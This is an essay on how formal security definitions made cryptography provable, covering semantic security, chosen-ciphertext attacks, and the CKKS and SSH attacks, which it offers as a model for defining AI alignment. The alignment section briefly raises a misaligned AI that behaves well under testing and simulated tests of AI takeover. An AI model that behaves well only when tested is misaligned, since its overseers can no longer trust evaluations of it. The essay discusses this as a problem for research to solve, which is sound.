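# Formal security definitions in cryptography as a precedent for defining AI alignment

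## How a security definition makes "secure" provable

A formal security definition in cryptography states mathematically what an attacker may see and do, how much computing power the attacker has, and which outcome counts as a break. Cryptographers have worked from such definitions since 1982. The definitions let them prove theorems about whether an encryption method is secure, whereas earlier designers could only report that nobody had broken their methods yet. Some AI researchers would like to define "aligned" precisely enough to do the same. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody has tested, but this definition is too loose to prove theorems about.

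Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, has written several essays on how the change in cryptography came about. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) describes the older way of working as a loop. Someone noticed a problem, devised a scheme for it and waited. If an interesting attack turned up, the designer revised the scheme and waited again. People trusted a scheme because clever people had tried to break it and failed. This practice lasted well past 1982. In the years after that, while working at IBM, Rogaway tried to find out what problem Kerberos, an authentication service from MIT, solved. Rogaway (2016) recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that one of the documents he found was a play in four acts. In the play, a developer named Athena proposes a design, a good-natured adversary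 named Euripides breaks it, and she keeps revising it until he has no more objections.

A user learns little about the next attacker from Euripides's silence, and nothing about what an attack would have to achieve in order to count. Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, remarked in Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable* that in 2,000 years people had never seriously asked what it means to break a cryptographic system. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students, asked this about encryption in 1982. They defined semantic security, under which a ciphertext helps no efficient adversary learn anything about the message except its length, and proved that a scheme of theirs met the definition. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, concedes in a footnote that this simplifies the history, because Manuel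 Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, did much the same for generating random-looking bits at almost the same time. The definition for random-looking bits is the easier one to analyze.

### The parts of a definition

Cryptography constantly needs random bits, and good ones can be hard to produce. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of truly random bits, called the seed, into a longer string that should look random. We need to define "look random" before we can prove that a generator is secure.

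Cryptographers begin with syntax, which specifies what kind of object something is but not how good it is. A pseudorandom generator is any function G that maps strings of n bits to strings of N bits, where N is larger than n. By this definition, if n = 100 and N = 200, a function that ignores its input and always outputs 200 zeros is a pseudorandom generator. It is a terrible one, but Rogaway insists on treating that as a separate matter, since nobody can say what an object should do before saying what it is.

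The next part of the definition is the threat model, which specifies what the adversary may see, do and compute. The adversary can be any algorithm within these limits, so nobody has to guess its method. Here it has a button, and each press gives it a 200-bit string. The adversary may contain a full description of G, but it never sees a seed.

The adversary uses these powers in a security game, a precisely specified experiment run by a challenger. The game has two versions. In game 1, the challenger answers each press by drawing a fresh random seed s and returning G(s). In game 0, it returns 200 truly random bits. The adversary eventually stops and outputs a single bit, its guess at which game it has been playing, and wins if the guess is right.

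A coin flip meets that condition half the time, so one correct guess means nothing. The last part of the definition, the advantage, measures how far the adversary does better than chance. Writing D (for "distinguisher") for the adversary:

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0]

An adversary that flips a coin outputs 1 half the time in either game, so its advantage is 0, while one that always identifies which game it is in has advantage 1.

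If a generator outputs only zeros, a distinguisher can press the button once and output 1 if it sees 200 zeros and 0 otherwise. In game 1 it always sees zeros, so it outputs 1 with probability 1. In game 0 a random string consists of 200 zeros with probability 2^-200. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2^-200, which is almost exactly 1. A generator that writes its 100-bit seed down twice can produce output that looks irregular to the eye, but a distinguisher that compares the two halves has advantage 1 − 2^-100. The definition needs no specific rule against zeros or repeated halves because it covers every way of telling the two games apart.

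It also covers an attack that defeats every generator. A distinguisher can press the button once and then compute G on all 2^100 seeds to see whether the string turns up. The string always turns up in game 1, but in game 0 it does so with probability at most 2^-100, because G has at most 2^100 outputs and there are 2^200 strings. So this distinguisher almost always wins, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. Albrecht estimates in *Definitions!*, a set of lecture slides, that all the ARM processor chips produced by 2020, about 190 billion, would perform roughly 2^100 operations if they ran at two billion operations a second for a hundred years. A usable definition therefore has to limit how much the adversary may compute, and it has to require only that the adversary's advantage be small, since an advantage of exactly zero is out of reach.

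### What a reduction proves

"G is secure" now means that every distinguisher within the limits has a tiny advantage. Testing cannot establish this, because the claim covers algorithms nobody has written yet. Cryptographers usually cannot prove it outright either, so they prove it on the assumption that some problem is hard. The proof is a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to that problem.

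Suppose G is a good generator with 200-bit outputs, and H is a generator that computes G(s) and drops the last 50 bits. H is also good, because any distinguisher against H can be turned into one against G. If a distinguisher has advantage 0.3 against H, a new distinguisher can cut each string it receives to 150 bits, pass it to the H-distinguisher, and copy the final answer. The H-distinguisher then receives exactly what H would produce if the strings came from G, and random 150-bit strings if they were random. The new distinguisher therefore has advantage 0.3 against G, with almost no extra computation. So if nobody can achieve that against G, nobody can achieve it against H. The argument assumes nothing about how the attack on H works, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented.

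*Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes the general form of a reduction as a simple wrapper around an attacker's program. Suppose a protocol is built on RSA, a public-key function that cryptographers believe is infeasible to invert without the secret key. If someone claims to have a program that breaks the protocol, the wrapper turns it into a program that breaks RSA. Anyone who believes that RSA is safe must then conclude that the claimed program does not exist.

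The belief about RSA is a hardness assumption, and the proof gives no evidence for it. Bellare thinks the name "provable security" is misleading for this reason and sometimes prefers "reductionist security". The evidence for the assumption is that clever people have attacked the problem for years and failed. Cryptographers relied on the same kind of evidence before 1982, but they now apply it to a small number of widely studied problems instead of thousands of protocols that few people study. This is a real gain because the protocols kept failing. A designer can use a good cipher badly, for instance by encrypting each block of a message separately, so that repeated blocks produce repeated ciphertext.

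A reduction also proves security only against the adversary that the threat model describes. If a real attacker can do something that this adversary cannot, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that attack. Rogaway points out that even the standard mathematical model leaves out the time real computation takes, the power it uses and the radiation it leaks.

### Polynomials and numbers

The early papers defined the remaining terms, "within the limits" and "tiny", using what cryptographers call the asymptotic approach. The scheme has a security parameter n, such as the length of the seed, which its user can make as large as desired. Adversaries may run for any time that is polynomial in n, and the scheme is secure if each of them has only negligible advantage, meaning an advantage smaller than the inverse of every polynomial once n is large enough. In symbols, ε(n) is negligible if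 for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n^-c for all n ≥ K. For example, 2^-n is negligible, but n^-10 is not. Albrecht explains that the advantage must be this small because an adversary can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then m attempts succeed with probability at most m·p, so a polynomial number of attempts, each with negligible probability, still has only a negligible chance of success. If p were n^-10, about n^10 attempts could be enough, and that number is polynomial in n.

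The asymptotic definition gives a clean yes or no, and theorists liked it, but it was no help in judging the ciphers that people were using. DES, for decades the standard block cipher (an algorithm that scrambles a fixed-size block of data under a secret key), has 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks, so there is no n to increase. Trying all 2^56 keys takes a fixed number of steps, so in the asymptotic sense an adversary that runs in constant time breaks DES, as it does any cipher of fixed size. Practitioners, as Bellare put it, need numbers, such as how many cycles of computation a scheme withstands and how many bits the key should have. They could in principle extract those from the theorists' proofs, but the two groups mostly ignored each other and went to different conferences.

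Bellare and Rogaway's alternative, concrete security, leaves "reasonable" and "small" undefined. A theorem in this style bounds the advantage an adversary can get from given amounts of time and data, and the user decides whether that bound is acceptable. Albrecht gives the example of requiring that no adversary running for 2^64 steps have an advantage of 2^-64 or more.

The result that made the case for the approach concerns CBC-MAC, a widely standardised way of using a block cipher to compute a short tag for a message, so that a receiver who shares the secret key can check where the message came from. In the game, the adversary collects correct tags for messages of its choice and then has to produce a correct tag for a new one. Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway proved that an adversary who sees q tagged messages, each n blocks long, succeeds with probability at most

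ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^l

where l is the block length in bits and ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with comparable effort. The proof requires all messages to have the same length, and CBC-MAC does in fact fail when lengths vary.

Rogaway calculates that if an attacker sees a billion tagged messages of one kilobyte each, using AES, the successor to DES, with 128-bit blocks, the chance of forgery is at most 2^-55, or about one in 36 million billion, above whatever weakness AES has. For DES, with its 64-bit blocks, the same billion messages push the fraction above 2,000, and since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem then promises nothing. This limit is only partly due to slack in the proof, since Bellare notes a known attack that forges tags after about 2^(l/2) messages, which for DES is about four billion. An engineer can use these figures to decide, for example,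 to change the key well before then, but could not do so with a guarantee that the scheme is "secure for sufficiently large n".

### Where definitions come from

Security definitions rarely seem obvious at first, even if one like Blum, Micali and Yao's can seem inevitable once explained. Albrecht's slides show students some failed definitions for block ciphers. If the requirement is that an attacker who sees the ciphertext does not learn the key, a "cipher" that outputs the message unchanged meets it. If the requirement is instead that the attacker does not learn the message, a cipher that scrambles the first half of the block and leaves the second half readable meets it, at least on a literal reading. Cryptographers settled on a stranger-looking definition, which requires that an adversary that submits blocks of its own choice be unable to tell the cipher, under a random key, from a random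 reshuffling of all possible blocks.

Few real attackers can submit arbitrary blocks like this. Rogaway defends the definition largely on the grounds that it works. Good ciphers such as AES seem to meet it, it rules out the weaknesses that the failed attempts were meant to exclude, and it makes later proofs simple. *An Obsession with Definitions* (Rogaway, 2019) argues more generally that cryptographers construct definitions to serve some community rather than discover them. The test of a definition is then what people manage to do with it, which takes years to find out. A definition can also be wrong. One that Rogaway published with Bellare, for protocols that distribute secret keys, wrongly required the adversary to make its decisive test as its last move. Charles Rackoff soon showed by example that the definition was too weak for some uses of those keys. Rogaway calls definitions "fundamentally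 fictions", in the sense that the people who write them attend to some things and ignore others that are still there.

Rogaway also thinks definitions are useful without any proofs. In 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme for authenticated encryption, which has to keep a message secret and also show that nobody has tampered with it. Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day according to his 2004 account, a couple of hours according to his 2012 account, and minutes according to his 2019 account. Other cryptographers also broke it quickly. He says he is not a skilled codebreaker, and he attributes his success to knowing the definition of authenticated encryption, which had appeared only about a year earlier and which the agency's designers apparently didn't know. People had wanted both properties for decades and had assumed that a designer could get them by encrypting and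 authenticating the message. Several ways of combining the two don't work, but nobody could say so clearly until somebody had defined what the combination was supposed to achieve.

### "Aligned" as a word without a test

Rogaway ended his 2004 paper with a guess that definitions could help other parts of computer science as much as they had helped cryptography, though he admitted he had no particular evidence for it. Alignment is a candidate because the word has no agreed formal definition.

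Writers on alignment often compare it to spaceflight. Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, likens alignment research to the technical work of getting a rocket to the correct destination. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses lost space probes to argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning an AI far more capable than people. Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The Viking 1 lander worked on the Martian surface for six years, until a software update overwrote the code that pointed its antenna.

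The success of a space probe is easier to judge than the alignment of an AI system. A probe enters orbit and sends data or it doesn't, and its builders can write that criterion down years before launch. Engineers had to reconstruct the likely cause of the Mars Observer loss, but nobody had to debate whether the mission had failed. "Aligned" has no agreed test of this sort. An AI system that behaves well in every trial might be aligned, or it might only have met situations in which a misaligned system would behave well too. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, observed in Communications of the ACM that security is tricky because it is often a negative property: the designer has to show that somebody else *cannot* do something. Alignment is similar because it is a claim about all situations, as security is a claim about all adversaries, and passing a list of tests doesn't establish such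 a claim.

Researchers can measure success once they have decided what to count. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, proposes testing alignment methods in many simulated environments. In each one, the experimenter writes a small program that defines failure, which might be unfairness or an AI takeover. In cryptographic terms, that program is a winning condition, and each experimenter can choose a different one.

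The lack of a shared criterion matters however much developers can learn from testing. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers must align a superintelligence without ever being able to test their methods thoroughly in the conditions that matter. A comment replying to *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. If he is right, they will need a way to tell a failed trial from a successful one. Otherwise, they will need a guarantee in advance, which requires a precise statement of what is guaranteed.

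## Encryption: from "unreadable" to semantic security

The natural requirement for encryption is that nobody can recover a message without the key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman built this requirement into public-key encryption when they proposed it in 1976. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps another key secret for decrypting. They modeled encryption as a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without the secret key. As far as anyone knows, RSA fits that description.

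### Why "hard to invert" is too weak

Suppose an official collects yes/no votes under an RSA key with the toy modulus 77 and exponent 7. A voter encrypts the number m as m^7 mod 77, the remainder on dividing m^7 by 77, and everyone has agreed to write "no" as 2 and "yes" as 3. A "no" then always becomes 51 and a "yes" 31. An eavesdropper who sees 31 can identify the vote without inverting the encryption, by encrypting 2 and 3 with the public key and checking which result matches. *Probabilistic Encryption using the Goldwasser–Micali (GM) method* (2018) describes the same attack on the messages 0 and 1. The attack would also work against a realistic 2,048-bit key, because it only requires encrypting the two possible votes, which any voter can do.

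In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) gave two reasons why a trapdoor function is not enough. One is that a function can be hard to invert on random numbers but easy to invert on the messages people actually send, such as English sentences. Their example was Michael Rabin's scheme, which encrypts m as m² mod N, where N is a product of two large primes. Rabin had proved that anyone who can decrypt can also factor N. For example, if N is 77, someone could pick a random number, say 2, and give its square, 4, to a program that decrypts. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The program receives only the 4, not the root that was picked, so half the time it returns 9 or 68. If it returns 9, then 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77.

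That proof needs a program that can decrypt the squares of random numbers, but a program might decrypt only meaningful messages, which are a vanishing fraction of all numbers. It would almost never decrypt the square of a random number, and if you gave it the square of a meaningful message, it would return the message you already had. Such a program could read everyone's messages without helping anyone factor N, so Rabin's theorem does not rule it out.

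The other reason is that a function can be hard to invert and still leak partial information about its input. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to find x from g^x mod p when p is a suitable large prime and g a suitable base, but it is easy to find out whether x is even. Goldwasser and Micali cared about this because they wanted to play poker over the telephone, where leaking the colour of a card spoils the game. Richard Lipton had shown that an existing protocol for telephone poker leaked one bit about cards that should have stayed hidden. Goldwasser and Micali also considered some repairs, such as hiding a one-bit message at an agreed position inside a large random number. None of these is safe in general, because the function might leak exactly that bit.

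### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali defined security by comparing an adversary who has the ciphertext with one who doesn't. This avoided having to list everything a ciphertext must hide, such as the message, each of its bits, and the sum of the bits. Goldreich (2019) recalls in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* that attempts to list the desired properties had frustrated earlier efforts to define security.

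Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, announced a scheme in which an adversary with the ciphertext "cannot obtain any information about the cleartext". No public-key scheme can literally do this because, as Reyzin explains in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message. The definition must require that nobody can extract the information in a reasonable amount of time.

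Reyzin states the definition with two experiments. Let S be any source of messages, f(m) whatever the adversary wants to know about the message m, and h(m) whatever it knows already from elsewhere. In the experiment with a ciphertext, the challenger draws m from S, generates the keys and encrypts m. It then gives an adversary A the ciphertext, the public key, h(m) and the length of m. In the experiment without a ciphertext, another algorithm B receives only h(m) and the length, which encryption does not hide. The scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient B such that, for all S, f and h,

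Pr[A outputs f(m)] − Pr[B outputs f(m)] ≤ ε(k)

where k is the security parameter and ε is negligible.

Suppose 60% of voters vote yes. B sees nothing, guesses "yes" every time and is right with probability 0.6. Under the RSA scheme above, A is always right. The difference is 0.4 however long the key is, so the scheme isn't semantically secure. Under a semantically secure scheme, A's probability of being right can't be noticeably higher than 0.6. The same definition covers every other question about the message, because f can be any function, even one that no computer could evaluate.

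Claude Shannon had defined a similar notion, perfect secrecy, in 1949. It requires that seeing the ciphertext leave the probability of every possible message unchanged, even for an adversary with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Micali described semantic security as a version of perfect secrecy for adversaries with bounded resources.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security is awkward to prove directly, since the proof has to deal with every source, every f and every h. Goldwasser and Micali therefore gave another definition, which cryptographers now usually present as a game:

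1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to choose a bit b, encrypts m_b, and sends the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a bit b′ as its guess at b.

The advantage is |Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 1] − Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 0]|, and the scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. This is usually called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), because the adversary can encrypt any messages it likes. The blog essay *Psst—It's The Definition* explains that the game is attractive because it involves no message distribution or property f, and the baseline is always one half.

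An adversary can beat any deterministic public-key scheme with advantage 1 by submitting "yes" and "no", encrypting both itself, and comparing the results with the ciphertext it is given. The definition therefore implies, before anyone has proposed a particular scheme, that a secure public-key scheme must be randomized, with many possible ciphertexts for each message.

### The Goldwasser–Micali scheme

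Goldwasser and Micali also had to show that some scheme could meet their definition. Their scheme relies on a problem that Gauss discussed in 1801. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some x² is divided by N. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can quickly test whether a number is a square by testing it modulo each prime, but nobody knows an efficient general method that works without the factors.

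In a toy version, the receiver chooses the primes 7 and 11 and keeps them secret. She publishes N = 77 and y = 6, which is not a square modulo 7 or modulo 11. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random r that has no factor in common with N, and sends

r² mod N for a 0, or y·r² mod N for a 1.

With r = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 24. With r = 3, they become 9 and 54. To decrypt 24, the receiver takes its remainder modulo 7, which is 3. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 24 is not a square and the bit is 1. Even with these tiny numbers, each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts. An eavesdropper who encrypts both answers probably won't produce the ciphertext she intercepted, and with a key of realistic size she has essentially no chance.

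The receiver must choose a y that is a non-square modulo both primes. Anyone can quickly compute a number's Jacobi symbol without knowing the factors, and it reveals whether the number is a non-square modulo exactly one of the two primes. If y were 3, which is a square modulo 11 but not modulo 7, anyone could use the Jacobi symbol to read every bit. Because 6 is a non-square modulo both primes, encryptions of 0 and 1 have the same Jacobi symbol.

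The toy scheme is insecure because anyone can factor 77. For large N, Goldwasser and Micali gave a reduction. Suppose an adversary can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. Encryptions of 0 are random squares, and encryptions of 1 are random non-squares with the same Jacobi symbol, so the adversary can identify squares better than chance. But it might be right only 51% of the time, and nobody would know which numbers it classifies correctly.

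The reduction decides whether a particular number q is a square by multiplying it by many fresh random squares. The products are random squares if q is a square and random non-squares otherwise. For example, multiplying 24 by 4, 9 and 25 gives 19, 62 and 61 modulo 77, none of which is a square. The reduction gives the products to the adversary, counts how often the adversary answers "square", and compares that count with the adversary's answers on squares the reduction generated itself. With enough repetitions, this gives the right answer about q almost every time. So an adversary with even a small edge would yield an efficient way to recognize squares, which the hardness assumption rules out. Goldwasser and Micali also proved that publishing y does not make the problem easier.

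Longer messages need a further argument, because the sender encrypts them bit by bit. Suppose an adversary distinguishes 000 from 111 with advantage 0.3. Consider the messages 000, 100, 110 and 111, each of which differs from the next in one bit. The adversary's probability of outputting 1 changes by 0.3 over the three steps, so it changes by at least 0.1 in one of them. The reduction finds that step by experiment and puts q in the position of the bit that changes. This turns an attack on long messages into an attack on single bits, but divides the advantage by the length of the message.

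The scheme is impractical for long messages because it encrypts each bit as a number as long as N. With a 1,024-bit N, a one-kilobyte message becomes a megabyte. The scheme was valuable because it showed that the definition could be met. Goldreich credits this work with leading later cryptographers to write a robust definition first and then construct something that meets it from a better-understood assumption. He adds that the work met with a lack of understanding for a couple of years.

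### Three definitions, one notion

By the mid-1980s, public-key encryption had three formal definitions of security: semantic security, the indistinguishability game, and one by Andrew Yao that drew on information theory. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (Micali, Rackoff and Sloan, 1987) proved that the three are equivalent, so a scheme that meets any of them meets the others.

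*GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof relating the two definitions above. Suppose a scheme fails the game because some adversary can distinguish encryptions of m₀ and m₁. If a source sends each message with probability 1/2, let f(m) indicate which one it sent. The adversary can then guess f(m) better than chance, so the scheme isn't semantically secure either.

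For the other direction, suppose an adversary A can guess f(m) from the ciphertext with probability p + δ, where p is the best possible probability without the ciphertext. A second adversary B draws two messages m₀ and m₁ from the source, receives an encryption of one of them, and runs A on it. If A's answer equals f(m₀) but not f(m₁), B guesses that the ciphertext contains m₀. In the opposite case B guesses m₁, and otherwise it flips a coin. A's answer matches f of the encrypted message with probability at least p + δ. It matches f of the other message with probability at most p, since the answer doesn't depend on that message. B's guess is therefore right with probability at least 1/2 + δ/2.

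Dodis and Ruhl had to restrict f to efficiently checkable properties, but their reduction loses much less than the original. It turns an edge of one in a thousand at guessing f into one of one in two thousand in the game, while the original proof would leave an edge on the order of one in a million. Both proofs establish the same asymptotic equivalence, but someone choosing a key length would much prefer the newer one.

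Micali and colleagues took the equivalence as evidence that cryptographers had found the right way to formalize security, since an arbitrary or slightly misjudged definition would be unlikely to coincide with two others that look so different. Reyzin similarly treats the equivalences as a sign that our understanding of encryption is robust. They are reasonable evidence about what it means for an eavesdropper to learn nothing, but not about the threat model, because all three definitions assumed the same adversary, one who taps the line and computes. If real attackers could do more than that, all three definitions would be wrong.

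### Letting the adversary ask for decryptions

Goldwasser and Micali knew of attacks less obvious than eavesdropping. In 1982, they and Po Tong had shown that an adversary who is also a user of the system can sometimes break it by communicating with other users. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary sends ciphertexts it has constructed to the holder of the secret key and learns something from how they decrypt.

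Their own scheme fails badly against this. An adversary who wants to read the ciphertext 24 can multiply it by 9, the square of 3, to get 62 modulo 77. The new ciphertext encrypts the same bit, so anyone who decrypts 62 for the adversary reveals the contents of 24. Plain RSA has a similar weakness. The "yes" vote in the earlier example was encrypted as 31. Multiplying 31 by 2^7 modulo 77 gives 41, which decrypts to 6. Halving that gives the original vote, 3.

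Moni Naor and Moti Yung published a stronger definition in 1990, along with a scheme that met it. In their game, the adversary can have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted until it receives the challenge, the ciphertext whose contents it has to guess. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary keep requesting decryptions after that point, for anything except the challenge itself. Cryptographers usually mean this last version when they refer to chosen-ciphertext security, and it rules out the trick of turning 24 into 62.

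In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed that an attacker could carry out a chosen-ciphertext attack with one bit of information per ciphertext, and that web servers were supplying that bit. Bleichenbacher noted that people often considered vulnerability to such attacks only theoretical. Practitioners had some reason to doubt that it mattered, since few real systems will decrypt messages for a stranger.

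The servers used SSL 3.0, a protocol for protecting web connections, with a padding format from the standard PKCS #1. Before applying RSA, the sender puts a zero byte, a byte with the value 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes and another zero byte in front of the message. The random bytes stop an eavesdropper from identifying the message by encrypting guesses and comparing the results with the ciphertext. If the decrypted data lacked this format, the server sent an error message and closed the connection, and otherwise it continued.

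An attacker who has recorded a ciphertext c can use this to recover the padded message m it contains, even though the server never sends her any part of a decrypted message. She picks a number s and sends c·s^e mod N, where e is the public exponent, and the server decrypts it to m·s mod N. The result usually lacks the right format, so the server reports an error. Occasionally it has the right format by chance, which tells her that m·s mod N begins with the bytes 0 and 2. This confines it to a narrow range and rules out most values of m. She uses what she has learned to choose the next s, and eventually each success cuts the remaining range for m roughly in half. Bleichenbacher estimated that about 2^20 ciphertexts, or a million, would be enough for a 1,024-bit key.

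In this case the definition came first, by seven years. Reyzin notes that people once believed the padding was secure even against chosen-ciphertext attacks, although one can prove very little about it. RSA's notice to its customers, preserved in cryptoanarchy.wiki's *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), listed SSL servers among the affected products but not secure e-mail, which has no server answering strangers' messages interactively. The next version of the standard, already in preparation, introduced OAEP, a padding with a security proof.

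### A scheme that met the definition and leaked its key

Unlike the PKCS #1 padding, the 2017 encryption scheme CKKS had a security proof, but Li and Micciancio (2021) still recovered its secret key in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*.

CKKS is a homomorphic scheme, so anyone can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could upload encrypted patient records, and a cloud service could compute an average from them. Such schemes let people transform ciphertexts by design, so they cannot meet the Rackoff–Simon definition, and their designers aim for IND-CPA instead. CKKS meets IND-CPA under a standard hardness assumption, and Li and Micciancio did not dispute the proof.

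Their attack is easiest to follow in a simplified version of the scheme. The secret key is a list of numbers s. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random list a and a small random error e, and publishes a together with

b = ⟨s, a⟩ + m + e (mod q)

where ⟨s, a⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Decryption subtracts ⟨s, a⟩ and leaves m + e. Most schemes then remove the error by rounding. CKKS leaves it in, on the grounds that real-world data is approximate anyway, and this makes long computations much cheaper.

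The error is also what protects the key. An eavesdropper who knows m can compute b − m, but this only gives her ⟨s, a⟩ + e, and nobody knows how to solve large systems of such equations efficiently when each contains an unknown error. If she also sees the decrypted result m + e, she can subtract that from b instead and get ⟨s, a⟩ exactly. Say q = 97 and the key is two numbers, s₁ and s₂. One ciphertext has a = (3, 7) and b = 23, and decrypts to 21. Another has a = (1, 2) and b = 68, and decrypts to 39. She now has

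3s₁ + 7s₂ = 2 and s₁ + 2s₂ = 29 (mod 97)

and school algebra gives s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 12. A real key has thousands of entries, but solving linear equations without errors is easy for a computer at that size too.

In IND-CPA, the adversary sees no decrypted results. This omission is harmless for exact schemes, because an adversary who knows the messages and the computation can work out the result. But a CKKS result contains information the adversary couldn't work out that way, and real users may well share results. In the hospital example, an investigator who legitimately receives one statistic might be able to recover the key and read every patient's record.

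Li and Micciancio tried the attack on the main open-source implementations, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. They computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials on encrypted data, running each setting 100 times. In most settings they recovered the key every time, within seconds. The exceptions involved extreme parameters, for which Li and Micciancio argue that a different attack would work in polynomial time. They didn't implement that attack because it needs computations that existing software can't do. They stress that the libraries implemented CKKS faithfully.

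The paper that presented the attack also introduced a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D. In the new game, the adversary can see decryptions of ciphertexts that honest users produced, provided that the result would be the same whichever of the two candidate messages the challenger had encrypted. For exact schemes, IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA, which helps explain why nobody had needed it before. For approximate schemes, it is strictly stronger, and security can depend on how many decryptions the adversary sees. Li and Micciancio construct schemes that are secure if users reveal some fixed number of decryptions and completely insecure if they reveal one more.

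CKKS remained in use. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues rank it among the most efficient homomorphic schemes and consider it particularly suitable for machine learning. Its users now have to decide who will see decrypted results and how much protection that requires. Three years after the attack, Alexandru, Al Badawi, Micciancio and colleagues (2024) reported that there was still "a lot of confusion" about how to set up the scheme securely for a given application.

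## SSH: a proof that left out part of the protocol

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote machines, run commands on them and copy files. Once two computers have agreed on keys, a part of SSH called the Binary Packet Protocol encrypts what they send and attaches a tag to each packet to expose tampering. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (2002), Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved that slightly modified versions of this protocol meet a strong form of chosen-ciphertext security. Seven years later, other cryptographers recovered plaintext from SSH with an attack that also applies to one of the proven versions. The attack did not depend on any mistake in the proof.

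### What the 2002 proof covered

SSH mostly used block ciphers in CBC mode, where the sender XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block and encrypts the result. (XOR gives a 1 where two bits differ and a 0 where they agree.) For the first block of a packet, SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet. An adversary who has seen that block knows what the sender will XOR into the next message. If she can also choose the message, she can cancel out the known value and test a guess about an earlier plaintext block. Wei Dai described an attack of this kind in 2002, so SSH as specified failed the indistinguishability game.

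Bellare and colleagues proposed four small repairs, each with a security proof. SSH-$NPC kept CBC mode but gave every packet a fresh random starting value and random padding. SSH-CTR switched to counter mode, in which the sender encrypts successive values of a counter and XORs the results with the message. The other two kept CBC mode and hid the starting value from the adversary.

The proofs use a version of the chosen-ciphertext game. Bellare and colleagues had to extend the usual definition because SSH uses each packet's number to compute its tag but doesn't send the number. Their challenger therefore counts packets. Once one decryption fails, every later request fails too, because SSH closes a connection after an error.

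The adversary in this game always submits a complete ciphertext and gets back either a message or an error symbol that is the same for every kind of failure. Real SSH packets arrive in pieces, and each packet begins with a length field that the model omitted.

### Reading plaintext through the length field

The first 4 bytes of an SSH packet give its length. SSH encrypts them along with everything else to make it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin and end. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the first block to read the length, then wait for that many bytes before it can check the tag. This means it acts on the length before checking that the length is genuine.

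In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used this to read encrypted data:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block that she wants to read, along with the block before it.
2. When the connection is quiet, she sends the recorded block to the server as the start of a new packet.
3. The server decrypts the block and interprets the first 32 bits of the result as a length.
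4. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time. The server waits until it has as many bytes as the length calls for, then checks the tag, finds it wrong, reports an error and closes the connection.
5. The attacker counts the bytes she sent, which tells her the length.

She now knows 32 bits of what the server got when it decrypted her block. These aren't yet the original plaintext, because the server XORed the block with a different predecessor this time. But she has seen both predecessors, and can correct for this:

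original plaintext = server's result ⊕ old predecessor ⊕ new predecessor

Suppose the length is 44, which ends in the bits 00101100. If the corresponding bits of the two predecessors are 10110001 and 11101101, the XOR of all three is 01110000, the code for the letter "p". Doing the same for the other three bytes gives four characters of the original text, perhaps the start of a password.

In this basic form, the attack always works, but the attacker has to send about 2^27 blocks on average, or two gigabytes, before the error appears. The attack is less reliable against OpenSSH, which together with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH implementations at the time. The SSH standard advises implementers to check that the length is reasonable, so that nobody can tie up a server by announcing an enormous packet. OpenSSH rejected any length above 2^18 with an error message. It then closed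 the connection without a message if the packet would not fill a whole number of blocks.

A transplanted block produces an effectively random length, which passes the first check with probability about 2^-14, or one in 16,384. When it passes, no error message arrives, so the attacker learns that the first 14 bits of the length are zero, which gives her 14 bits of plaintext. With probability about 2^-18, or one in 262,144, the length passes both checks and the server waits for more data. She can then continue as above and recover all 32 bits after sending at most 2^14 blocks.

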